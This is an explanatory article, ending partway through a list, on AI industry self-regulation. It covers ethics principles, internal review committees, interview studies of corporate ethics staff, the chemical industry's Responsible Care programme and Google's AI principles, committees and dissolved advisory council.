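# How AI developers regulate themselves: ethics teams, review boards and voluntary safety rules

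## What it means for AI developers to regulate themselves

Under self-regulation, the members of an industry write, apply and enforce their own rules without being legally required to. In artificial intelligence (AI), those members are the companies that build AI systems. For most of the field's commercial history, their own rules have done more than any statute to govern what they build, test and release. These rules range from a page of principles on a website to procedures that let a committee hold back a product.

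A law such as the European Union's AI Act binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and public authorities can punish violations. A company that breaks its own rule may lose staff, customers or reputation, but it generally faces no fine, and it can drop the rule whenever it likes.

Rules that companies write but the state enforces fall between the two. In the United States, for example, every brokerage firm must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and can change them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a similar body for AI. The closest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading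 AI developers, but Thomas notes that it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Such arrangements can also become more like ordinary law. A history from the Cato Institute describes how Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975, after private regulators in finance had fallen short, and how authority then passed gradually from the private bodies to the agency.

At the end of 2026, safety rules for AI developers in the United States remain mostly voluntary. A draft executive order to create a FINRA-like body stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described this as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

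### The instruments and how they spread

Most companies began with principles, which are short public statements of the values their products should respect, such as fairness or privacy. Some also hired an ethics team, whose job is to find and reduce the social harms of the company's products. An ethics team may give advice whenever a colleague asks, but in an internal review, staff examine a product or sale at a fixed point before it goes ahead. An ethics board is a group, often including outsiders, that advises a company on what it should or should not build.

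Two other instruments became common later. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do when it finds them. They come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. Either may involve a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices.

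Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for every document they could find that contained ethical principles or guidelines for AI, and counted 84, some 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. Universities, charities, professional societies and international bodies were behind most of the rest, so the trend was not only corporate. Transparency came up in 73 documents and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them, and the documents differed widely on what the shared terms meant and how to put them into practice. For example, data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

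Three years later *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 such documents. By then companies had also begun to set up boards and reviews, including Google's short-lived outside council in 2019. In 2023 companies made pledges to governments. According to the Berkeley law professor Gadinis in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), by September 2026 every major AI laboratory published a safety framework, and every model came with a system card, a document that lists what the model cannot do and where it fails. California's law is a hybrid of self-regulation and state regulation, because since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks but lets them choose the content.

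### The case for self-regulation

People outside an AI company rarely know its models as well as the people who trained them. Details of the training data, training methods and safety tests are trade secrets or unwritten knowledge that only a few engineers have. A government that wanted to hire such engineers would have to compete with pay of roughly $1 million a year, the benchmark used for a private regulator's staff in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Companies can also change a rule in weeks, which helps when each generation of models can do things the last could not.

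Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) that self-regulation will be a primary means of governing AI in the near term, whatever anyone would prefer. Gavoor reasons that Congress is slow and factional, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and companies have more ways to challenge its rules and penalties. AI policy also changes from one president to the next, while the states pass inconsistent laws. Even when a legislature acts, Gavoor warns in a passage quoted by City Journal, "regulatory text ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline."

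Companies also have a selfish reason to regulate themselves well, because doing so reduces the threat of outside regulation. A company that fears a clumsy law therefore has an incentive to pay for good private rules. Gavoor calls credible self-regulation economically rational for this reason.

There is some evidence that companies act before anyone compels them. Before DeepMind released AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, it consulted more than thirty outside experts in biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights, and according to Gadinis, their advice shaped the release. Gadinis also argues that the European Union's AI Act copied the structure of rule-writing, executive review and monitoring that companies had already built. If so, self-regulation is a way to try out rules before they become law. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, warns that a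 legislature that turns company rules into law may also turn the company's priorities into law, without the public having had a say in them.

Gavoor's case is narrower than it may look. The private bodies in his article range from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions, and the features he thinks make a scheme credible, such as transparent and fair procedures, take resources to build. Most of the schemes AI companies have set up are closer to voluntary codes. Gavoor treats competition law as the central legal limit, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the rules against cartels.

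### The case against

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, sat on the council that Google set up in 2014 to deal with the European "right to be forgotten" and on its 2019 AI ethics council. In *From self-regulation to legal compliance*, Floridi (2021) accepts nearly all of the case for self-regulation, agreeing that companies could have written rules with more insight and speed than legislators, prevented disasters and prepared themselves for later laws. But Floridi concludes, "Unfortunately, it did not work." Companies answered the ethical problems of AI with hundreds of codes and declarations, Floridi writes, while their leaders proved unable or reluctant to change how they behaved. Floridi does credit the period with some good analysis and with contributions to European legislation.

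Floridi's verdict carries weight because he took part in the project and had wanted it to succeed, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement. He also declared that the era of self-regulation as the main option was over, and expected legal compliance to replace it soon. This fairly described Europe's direction, but five years later the United States was still relying on company promises.

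A harsher reading is that the codes were never meant to change behaviour. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argues that much talk of ethics in technology policy offers an easy alternative to government regulation. Displaying ethical commitments mainly to improve a company's image or avert regulation is called ethics washing, a term Wagner credits to the legal scholar Chris Marsden. Wagner gives the example of a conference panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but declined responsibility for a scandal in which it had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

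Gavoor and Wagner both think that companies adopt ethical rules partly to avoid state regulation, but Gavoor expects this motive to produce good rules, while Wagner expects rules that are just for show. The motive alone therefore doesn't show whether a given rule is ethics washing. That depends on how the rule is built, for which Wagner offers minimum criteria. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and someone independent should oversee the process. The company should explain its decisions and justify why it chose some values over others. Its ethics should not replace people's legal rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, uses "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake of dismissing ethical work altogether because companies have misused the word "ethics".

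Competition makes even sincere rules hard to keep. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs to fund the next model. Thomas calls this a collective action problem. Every company might accept the delay if its rivals did too, but one company's promise does not bind the others.

*We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports the companies' own accounts alongside US Senate testimony from former insiders about the pressures on self-regulation. The companies said they were keeping their pledges and running internal and external security tests before release. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that she had learned there "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's civic integrity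 and responsible AI teams, told senators that those teams no longer existed. Former insiders who agree to testify are not a random sample of staff, but they had seen the arrangements first-hand.

Companies also do not always want the state to supply what their own rules lack. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate that the government license the most advanced models. Two years later he warned that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) recounts this reversal in its discussion of the limits of self-governance.

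### A test from the chemical industry

Motives and testimony provide only limited support for the argument. A comparison between chemical firms that signed up to a voluntary code and those that did not provides better evidence.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading American trade association for the industry, created a programme called Responsible Care. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and the public blamed chemical firms in general for disasters such as the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but let each firm set its own targets, so a firm could satisfy the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes and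 releases" by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed itself once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the code.

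In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, had worked without formal penalties. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants above a certain size must report their toxic chemical emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared them with the rest of the industry.

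King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is far worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Big plants also emit more than small ones, so for each year and each branch of the industry they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by the gap between its actual and expected emissions. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next. They then compared the improvement of members and non-members, adjusting for firm size, current emissions, sector, how well known the firm was and how much of its business was in chemicals.

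Members improved more slowly than non-members. The firm-level gap was 0.045 points a year (standard error 0.014), or roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. King and Lenox then ran a stricter model that controls for all lasting differences between firms. The estimate stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant, in large part because such a model can detect an effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. Membership brought no visible gain, and it may have done harm, though that is less certain.

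Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but the acceleration after 1990 came almost entirely from firms outside the programme. In the main firm-level estimate, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members.

These results have limits, most of which King and Lenox point out. Their main models explained less than a tenth of the variation in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did, or improved in areas the register does not record, such as accidents. Firms also chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The industry replied that the programme had since changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system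 and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

Scholars disagreed about whether the code could work without penalties. Some expected it to, because laggards would feel shame before their peers, managers would absorb new norms and firms would share good methods. Others expected opportunism. A firm with a poor record gains the most from a membership that makes it look like everybody else, so a code that cannot turn firms away will attract bad performers, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once inside, the firm can let its efforts slacken because nobody is checking, which is called moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding: a failure often harms the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the expensive work to others. The data supported the scholars who expected opportunism.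 Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and membership did not speed up their improvement.

King and Lenox contrast this with American nuclear power, where the plant operators' own institute had, by one scholar's account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so penalties may not explain the whole difference. King and Lenox hypothesize from the contrast that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and informed enough to know what is going on.

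AI differs from the chemical industry in ways that make self-regulation easier in some respects and harder in others. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and a small group is easier to watch. But most AI self-regulation consists of a single company's rules for itself, without even a trade association to embarrass companies that fall behind. King and Lenox could measure emissions only because federal law required chemical plants to report them. AI has no equivalent register of harms, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows the code it has published.

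### Ways around a safeguard, and five questions

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. It can result from neglect, whereas circumvention means that somebody actively defeats a safeguard that would otherwise have worked. There are five ways to do this. Suppose that a company has promised not to launch a chatbot for children until its safety committee approves.

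1. Skipping the review: the product team calls the chatbot a homework tool and launches it without telling the committee.
2. Overruling the review: the committee votes no, and the chief executive launches anyway.
3. Rewriting the rule: a week before the launch, the company narrows the promise to children under eight.
4. Removing the reviewers: after a critical report, the company dissolves the committee and gives its work to the product team.
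5. Getting the reviewers to approve what the rule was meant to stop: managers allow the committee one afternoon and a summary without the worst test results, and it votes yes.

Not every such event is an abuse. Companies have good reasons to correct a bad rule or merge two teams, and a chief executive who rejects the advice of a purely advisory board has broken no promise. The timing, the company's stated reasons and whatever replaced the old safeguard usually help to distinguish abuses from legitimate decisions.

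Five questions help show how far a safeguard can be relied on, including who writes the rule and who checks that it is followed. Under Responsible Care, the trade association wrote the rules but let each firm choose its own targets, and each firm checked itself. Gadinis admires much of what AI companies have built but thinks self-checking is their great weakness too, since "nobody independent checks that the process happened". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI laboratories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

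Forms of self-regulation differ in whether the checker can stop a release, whether the findings are published, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules. A committee whose approval the company needs has more power than an auditor who may only write a report, and a chemical firm's self-assessment could not stop anything. If the findings go only to the company or its trade association, the public has to take the result on trust. A chemical firm that broke the rules could in theory lose its membership, but none had ever been expelled.

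## What ethics staff can do: interview studies and an experiment

Most of the ethics teams that researchers have studied could advise the people building a product but could not stop them from launching it. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with their staff, because outsiders rarely see internal reviews.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 ethics staff at companies with more than 1,000 employees, when such jobs were still new. *Owning Ethics* calls them "ethics owners", because companies call the person responsible for a project across the company its owner. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. They often struggled to say how their company defined ethics, or whether they should report to a technical executive or to someone like the chief lawyer. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot, an argument that ethics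 staff in later studies were still making to their superiors.

### From hearing of a product to changing it

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) give the most detailed account of the daily work of ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics*. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States. Five of the companies mainly sold software to businesses, and three ran social media platforms. The participants were mostly engineers, product managers and researchers, and each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

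An ethics team first has to find out that a product exists. Where no rule required product teams to report their plans, ethics staff got to know product managers, gave workshops and asked around. Even then, some release dates stayed secret. One participant's team had its own engineers and designers but no product, and was supposed to find products to work on. The product teams that agreed were often those where somebody already cared about fairness and had spare time, so the products that got attention were not necessarily the riskiest.

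When choosing what to work on, participants favoured products with very many users, problems that were easy to fix, and anything already in the news. They then needed access to the product and a way to measure the harm. To test a model for fairness, for example, they would compare how well it worked for different groups of people. Companies often lack data on users' race or other characteristics, so some teams used language, region or postal code as a rough substitute. Sometimes the product team did not help. One participant never got access to an interface that behaved like the real product, and could audit the product only by writing scripts to scrape its outputs.

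The ethics team then presents its results and proposes changes, and the product team decides which to accept and whether they must come before the launch or can wait for a later version. In one case, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI system because people might misuse them. The product team regarded that function as an exciting feature to sell. After some negotiation, it kept the function and accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

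Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem requires little from the product team, whereas fixing it may mean delaying the launch or removing a feature. Product teams therefore liked quick patches. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its main new products, and the list broke other systems at the company. Many participants could describe in detail how they identified problems but admitted they had little insight into the final decision.

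At some companies, product teams had to pass a formal responsible AI review before release, along with reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. They submitted test results and an assessment of possible harms, and senior leaders sometimes flagged data that looked cherry-picked. Teams had to make essential changes before releasing the product. Such reviews often began as optional and became compulsory once leaders backed them.

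Formal reviews strengthened the position of ethics staff but did not always give them a veto. A scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures joined the work on a major product three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked why good intentions so often failed to produce results. They spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, and interviewed 25 people. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. The researchers included four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, to learn how they saw ethics staff.

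The interviewees rarely met open hostility, and engineers and product managers generally said they were happy to help. But three features of the companies hindered the ethics work.

Product launches took priority. Leaders set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money needed to fix ethics problems. Advice worked best while a product was still an idea, because the team could easily change direction. But product teams often came to the ethics staff after they had already trained the model, when following the same advice meant rushing to make changes before the deadline.

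Ethics was also hard to express in the metrics that companies used to reward people. Many technology companies judge teams by their contribution to a "North Star" metric, a main measure of success such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, where his job was to find proof that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down to prevent harm. He saw no firm proof while he worked there, so the company carried on as before. When another interviewee recommended software for testing fairness, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, but often neither the law nor the research literature specified a required score.

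Finally, frequent reorganisations broke the working relationships that the staff relied on. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Losing these relationships was especially damaging because a team without formal authority gets things done through people it knows.

Ahlawat and colleagues heard much the same about deadlines and harms that are hard to quantify. But the two studies are not entirely independent, because both recruited through LinkedIn and personal referrals in a small profession at around the same time, and some people may have been interviewed for both.

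### Decoupling and personal risk

Sociologists developed the idea of decoupling long before AI companies had ethics teams. A school principal may announce a policy to improve teaching without being in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Ali and colleagues distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which people carry out the policy but it has little effect on the result. They think AI ethics is especially prone to the second gap. Companies hire the staff, build the testing tools and hold the meetings, but whether a product changes depends on who happens to be present.

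Unlike ethics washing, decoupling doesn't require insincerity. A company can mean to follow its ethics policy and still leave it with little effect by setting deadlines, rewarding growth and rearranging its teams for ordinary business reasons.

People outside the ethics team sometimes do not notice the policy at all. A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company, and his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Replies from six acquaintances are weak evidence, but product managers are the sort of people ethics staff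 most need to reach.

Decoupling also explains why the risk of objecting falls on individuals. If a company required an ethics sign-off before every launch, refusing one would be an ordinary part of somebody's job. Without such a rule, a launch stops only if someone, often a junior employee, asks for it to stop and so threatens colleagues' deadlines and bonuses. One interviewee, who had started his company's ethics work, left because he expected to discover a serious problem and have to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

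Ethics jobs were insecure even for people who kept quiet. Companies laid off several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, some before the study and some after. At one company, a senior ethics employee lost their job and a volunteer informally took over part of the work.

### The arguments that persuaded product teams

Staff who could not give orders had to persuade, and Ahlawat and colleagues describe three ways in which they did so.

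The most effective tactic was to present an ethical problem as a legal one. One participant explained that if a single lawyer says regulation requires a change, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Whole teams existed to document models or make ad delivery fairer because existing or expected laws required it.

Ethics staff also presented their work as quality control. A chatbot that insults its users or invents facts is a worse product, so a product manager has a commercial reason to fix it. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

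The last opportunity was a crisis, such as an election, a period of unrest or a public scandal, when companies gave ethics staff more control than usual. Some of what staff built during these periods lasted. For example, one engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content in high-risk periods led to a broader project on such content.

These arguments got results, but they also limited what staff could raise. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. At one company, a team that had worked on transparency and explaining the model's decisions moved to legal compliance, and its broader work suffered. An engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team objected that such a small share of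 content would not help it meet its main targets. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software term for the most basic version a company can release.

Moss and Metcalf had already described a related bias in *Ethics Owners* (2020). Ethics staff found it easier to argue for limiting a harm than for benefiting users, and their companies had data only on users, which made harm to everyone else hard to see. For example, a firm that sells a doorbell camera has far more data on its customers than on the neighbours they film.

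Many participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* sincerely believed that an ethical product and a good product were the same thing, so ethics staff were not always hiding their real views. Several also thought that product managers should make the final decision, because managers had to weigh costs and benefits that an ethics team did not see. Narrow arguments may often have been the only way to get any change.

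### Does reading a code of ethics help?

A company could try to avoid these negotiations by giving every developer a code of ethics and trusting them to follow it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether this works. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

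The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each filled in an online questionnaire and imagined having just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 29 of the students and 49 of the professionals to read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. These participants saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

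Everyone then worked through 11 short scenarios in random order, choosing between two actions for each one or saying they were unsure. The scenarios covered topics such as collecting users' data, copying other people's work and being honest with customers. The researchers based most of them on questions that developers had posted on an internet forum and took the rest from an earlier business ethics experiment.

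The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or for professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the students who had barely looked at the code.

In some scenarios the code could do little to improve the answers. In one, participants had to decide whether to download company data to a personal drive to work at home, and nearly all the students chose to stay late at the office, with or without the code. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official inspections and reduced pollution only during them. Here the code could have improved many more answers, but 21 of the 49 professionals with the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 without it.

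Knowing about the scandal itself may have influenced students more. When asked after the questionnaire whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned Volkswagen, and none of them had agreed to write the software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to agree (p = 0.013). However, students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways.

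The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code and 50% of those without it picked the same option, but even this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many scenarios. They measured what people said they would do and offered only two actions. Because the control group also read that the company had high standards, the experiment shows only that the code had no detectable effect beyond that of a general appeal to ethics. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that codes reduced unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

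McNamara and colleagues mention that a code can also give employees a reason to refuse when someone asks them to do wrong. The experiment didn't test this use, because none of the participants had a boss pressing them for an answer.

### What has changed since

The interviews described above took place in 2023 or earlier. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do this work in companies. In the early studies, a few enthusiasts usually improvised fairness testing, often after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, regular tests, compulsory checklists and oversight committees. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also notes that many employees are now formally assigned to consider responsible AI, whereas earlier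 efforts depended on self-motivated advocates.

One of the barriers is now slightly lower at some companies, where documenting how a model behaves counts towards an employee's performance targets, so at least part of the work is rewarded.

Different studies interviewed different people, so some of the apparent progress may come from changes in the samples. One study in the review avoids this problem because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Teams remain understaffed, and people interviewed for studies in 2024 and 2025 said that short deadlines left them time for only superficial bias checks. Start-ups did worse than large companies.

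Deng and colleagues warn that the new committees and paperwork may become "symbolic compliance", which satisfies a regulator without changing the product. This would be another, more professional form of decoupling. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI staff, so they had no obvious motive to criticize the industry harshly.

Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants, and the researchers call for work on frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear how far the findings apply to companies where the AI model is the main product and the pace is even faster.

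### What interviews cannot show

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran a controlled experiment. Interviews are useful for learning how a negotiation goes wrong, but they can't measure how often that happens.

Interview findings depend partly on who agrees to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, since frustrated employees may be keener to speak, but people who know about the worst cases may have the most to lose. The product managers who turned down a particular piece of advice also seldom get to explain their decision.

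Successes are also harder to see than failures. A product team that expects a review may drop a harmful feature before anyone examines it, and the ethics staff may never hear of it. Even when they cause a change, it is hard to say what harm would have followed without it. Failures can make the news. Participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that people inside the companies already knew about some of the problems that dominated coverage after generative AI products came out, but the companies had not made fixing them a priority.

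Surveys have not settled the matter. Ali and colleagues cite one in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. The 80% figure does not measure how often this happened, since it would include an auditor who had 19 recommendations carried out and one not.

Companies could produce better evidence themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves an update even though it exceeds a set limit on a measure of bias. This would take little extra work for a company that already measures bias before each update, but the public would learn the result only if the company chose to publish it.

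## Google: published principles, an outside council and a research team

Google has tried most of the methods described so far: published principles, internal review committees, an outside council and a team of ethics researchers. It introduced the principles and committees after a staff protest in 2018.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance drone footage as part of the military's efforts to find targets. When employees learned that Google was a partner, thousands signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned in May. Google's leaders at first defended the contract, then announced around the start of June that they would not renew it.

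On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, calling them "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. They set out seven aims. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. Google also promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

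- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These promises left Google a lot of discretion. The first was a balancing test that Google itself would apply. The second depended on a technology's main purpose, so it is unclear whether it would have ruled out Maven, whose software sorted video and did not fire weapons. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

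Later in 2018, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over a later military deal.

### Committees that could refuse a sale

Google had committees of its own staff apply the principles. Reuters (2021) described three of them after interviewing the executives in charge. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, ruled on questions for the whole company. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other businesses, had two committees, known internally as Lemonaid and Iced Tea.

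In September 2020 Google Cloud considered building a custom AI system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. Cloud's managers hoped to get into a market early that they thought might grow to billions of dollars a year. The proposal went to Lemonaid, a committee of roughly 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who review potential deals. The committee concluded that the system would have to learn from past lending data, and could therefore repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other groups. In October it voted unanimously against the proposal.

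Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year. This time it also adopted a policy of rejecting every deal that involved creditworthiness until researchers found better ways to deal with the bias. The committee told the sales team that Cloud still hoped to develop such products one day.

The other two committees restricted software that reads emotions from faces. The company-wide council held back new emotion-reading services in 2020, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. Iced Tea then blocked Cloud's plan to add 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, to an existing tool. It also began to review the four emotions the tool had recognised since 2015: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

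These committees could refuse a sale that the business wanted, whereas most of the ethics staff in the interview studies could only advise. But the examples come from the executives who ran the reviews, who had an incentive to choose favorable ones. The lending decision became public only when Reuters reported it eleven months later. Without a list of all the decisions, outsiders cannot tell how often the committees approved proposals. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but considered this unrealistic.

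### An outside council that lasted nine days

Google also tried to bring in outsiders. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, who ran the company's global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to complement its internal reviews (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). He told a conference that the council would review Google's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). In writing, Google (2019) gave the members a vaguer remit, which was to "consider complex challenges" and offer diverse perspectives "to inform our work".

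VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) reported that the council's eight members would meet four times that year, with a summary of their findings due by the end of the year. The plans neither allowed the council to stop a product nor required Google to respond to its advice.

The council's membership drew objections at once. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on gay and transgender people, immigrants and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived the worries about military work that Maven had raised. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew within days because he did not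 think the council was the right forum for work on fairness. Another member, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, defended having a range of political views on the council and did not believe Google wanted it just for show.

The petition had asked Google to remove one member, but on 4 April Google dissolved the whole council before it had held a meeting. Google explained that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

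The council had blocked nothing, and the pressure to close it came from staff who wanted a more credible one, so closing it was not clearly circumvention. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), suggested that a better board would meet more often, involve more of the people affected and publish specific recommendations. Google would have to say whether it had followed them and why.

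### The Ethical AI team and the disputed paper

Margaret Mitchell formed a small research team on ethical AI at Google in late 2017. From September 2018 she led it with Timnit Gebru, known for showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on Black women than on white men. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a team of about a dozen that had no authority over products and relied on persuasion. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself because nobody had assigned engineers to do it.

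The team's persuasion sometimes worked. After a team member had a quiet chat with an engineer, Gmail's suggested replies stopped using "he" by default for engineers. The team also helped convince Google to sell face recognition only to vetted media customers and only to identify public figures, while Microsoft and Amazon sold it for almost any use.

In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the risks of large language models. These are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, and one of them, BERT, already helped to run Google's search engine. The paper contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised its four concerns:

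- Training the models uses a lot of energy, and the benefits go mostly to rich organisations.
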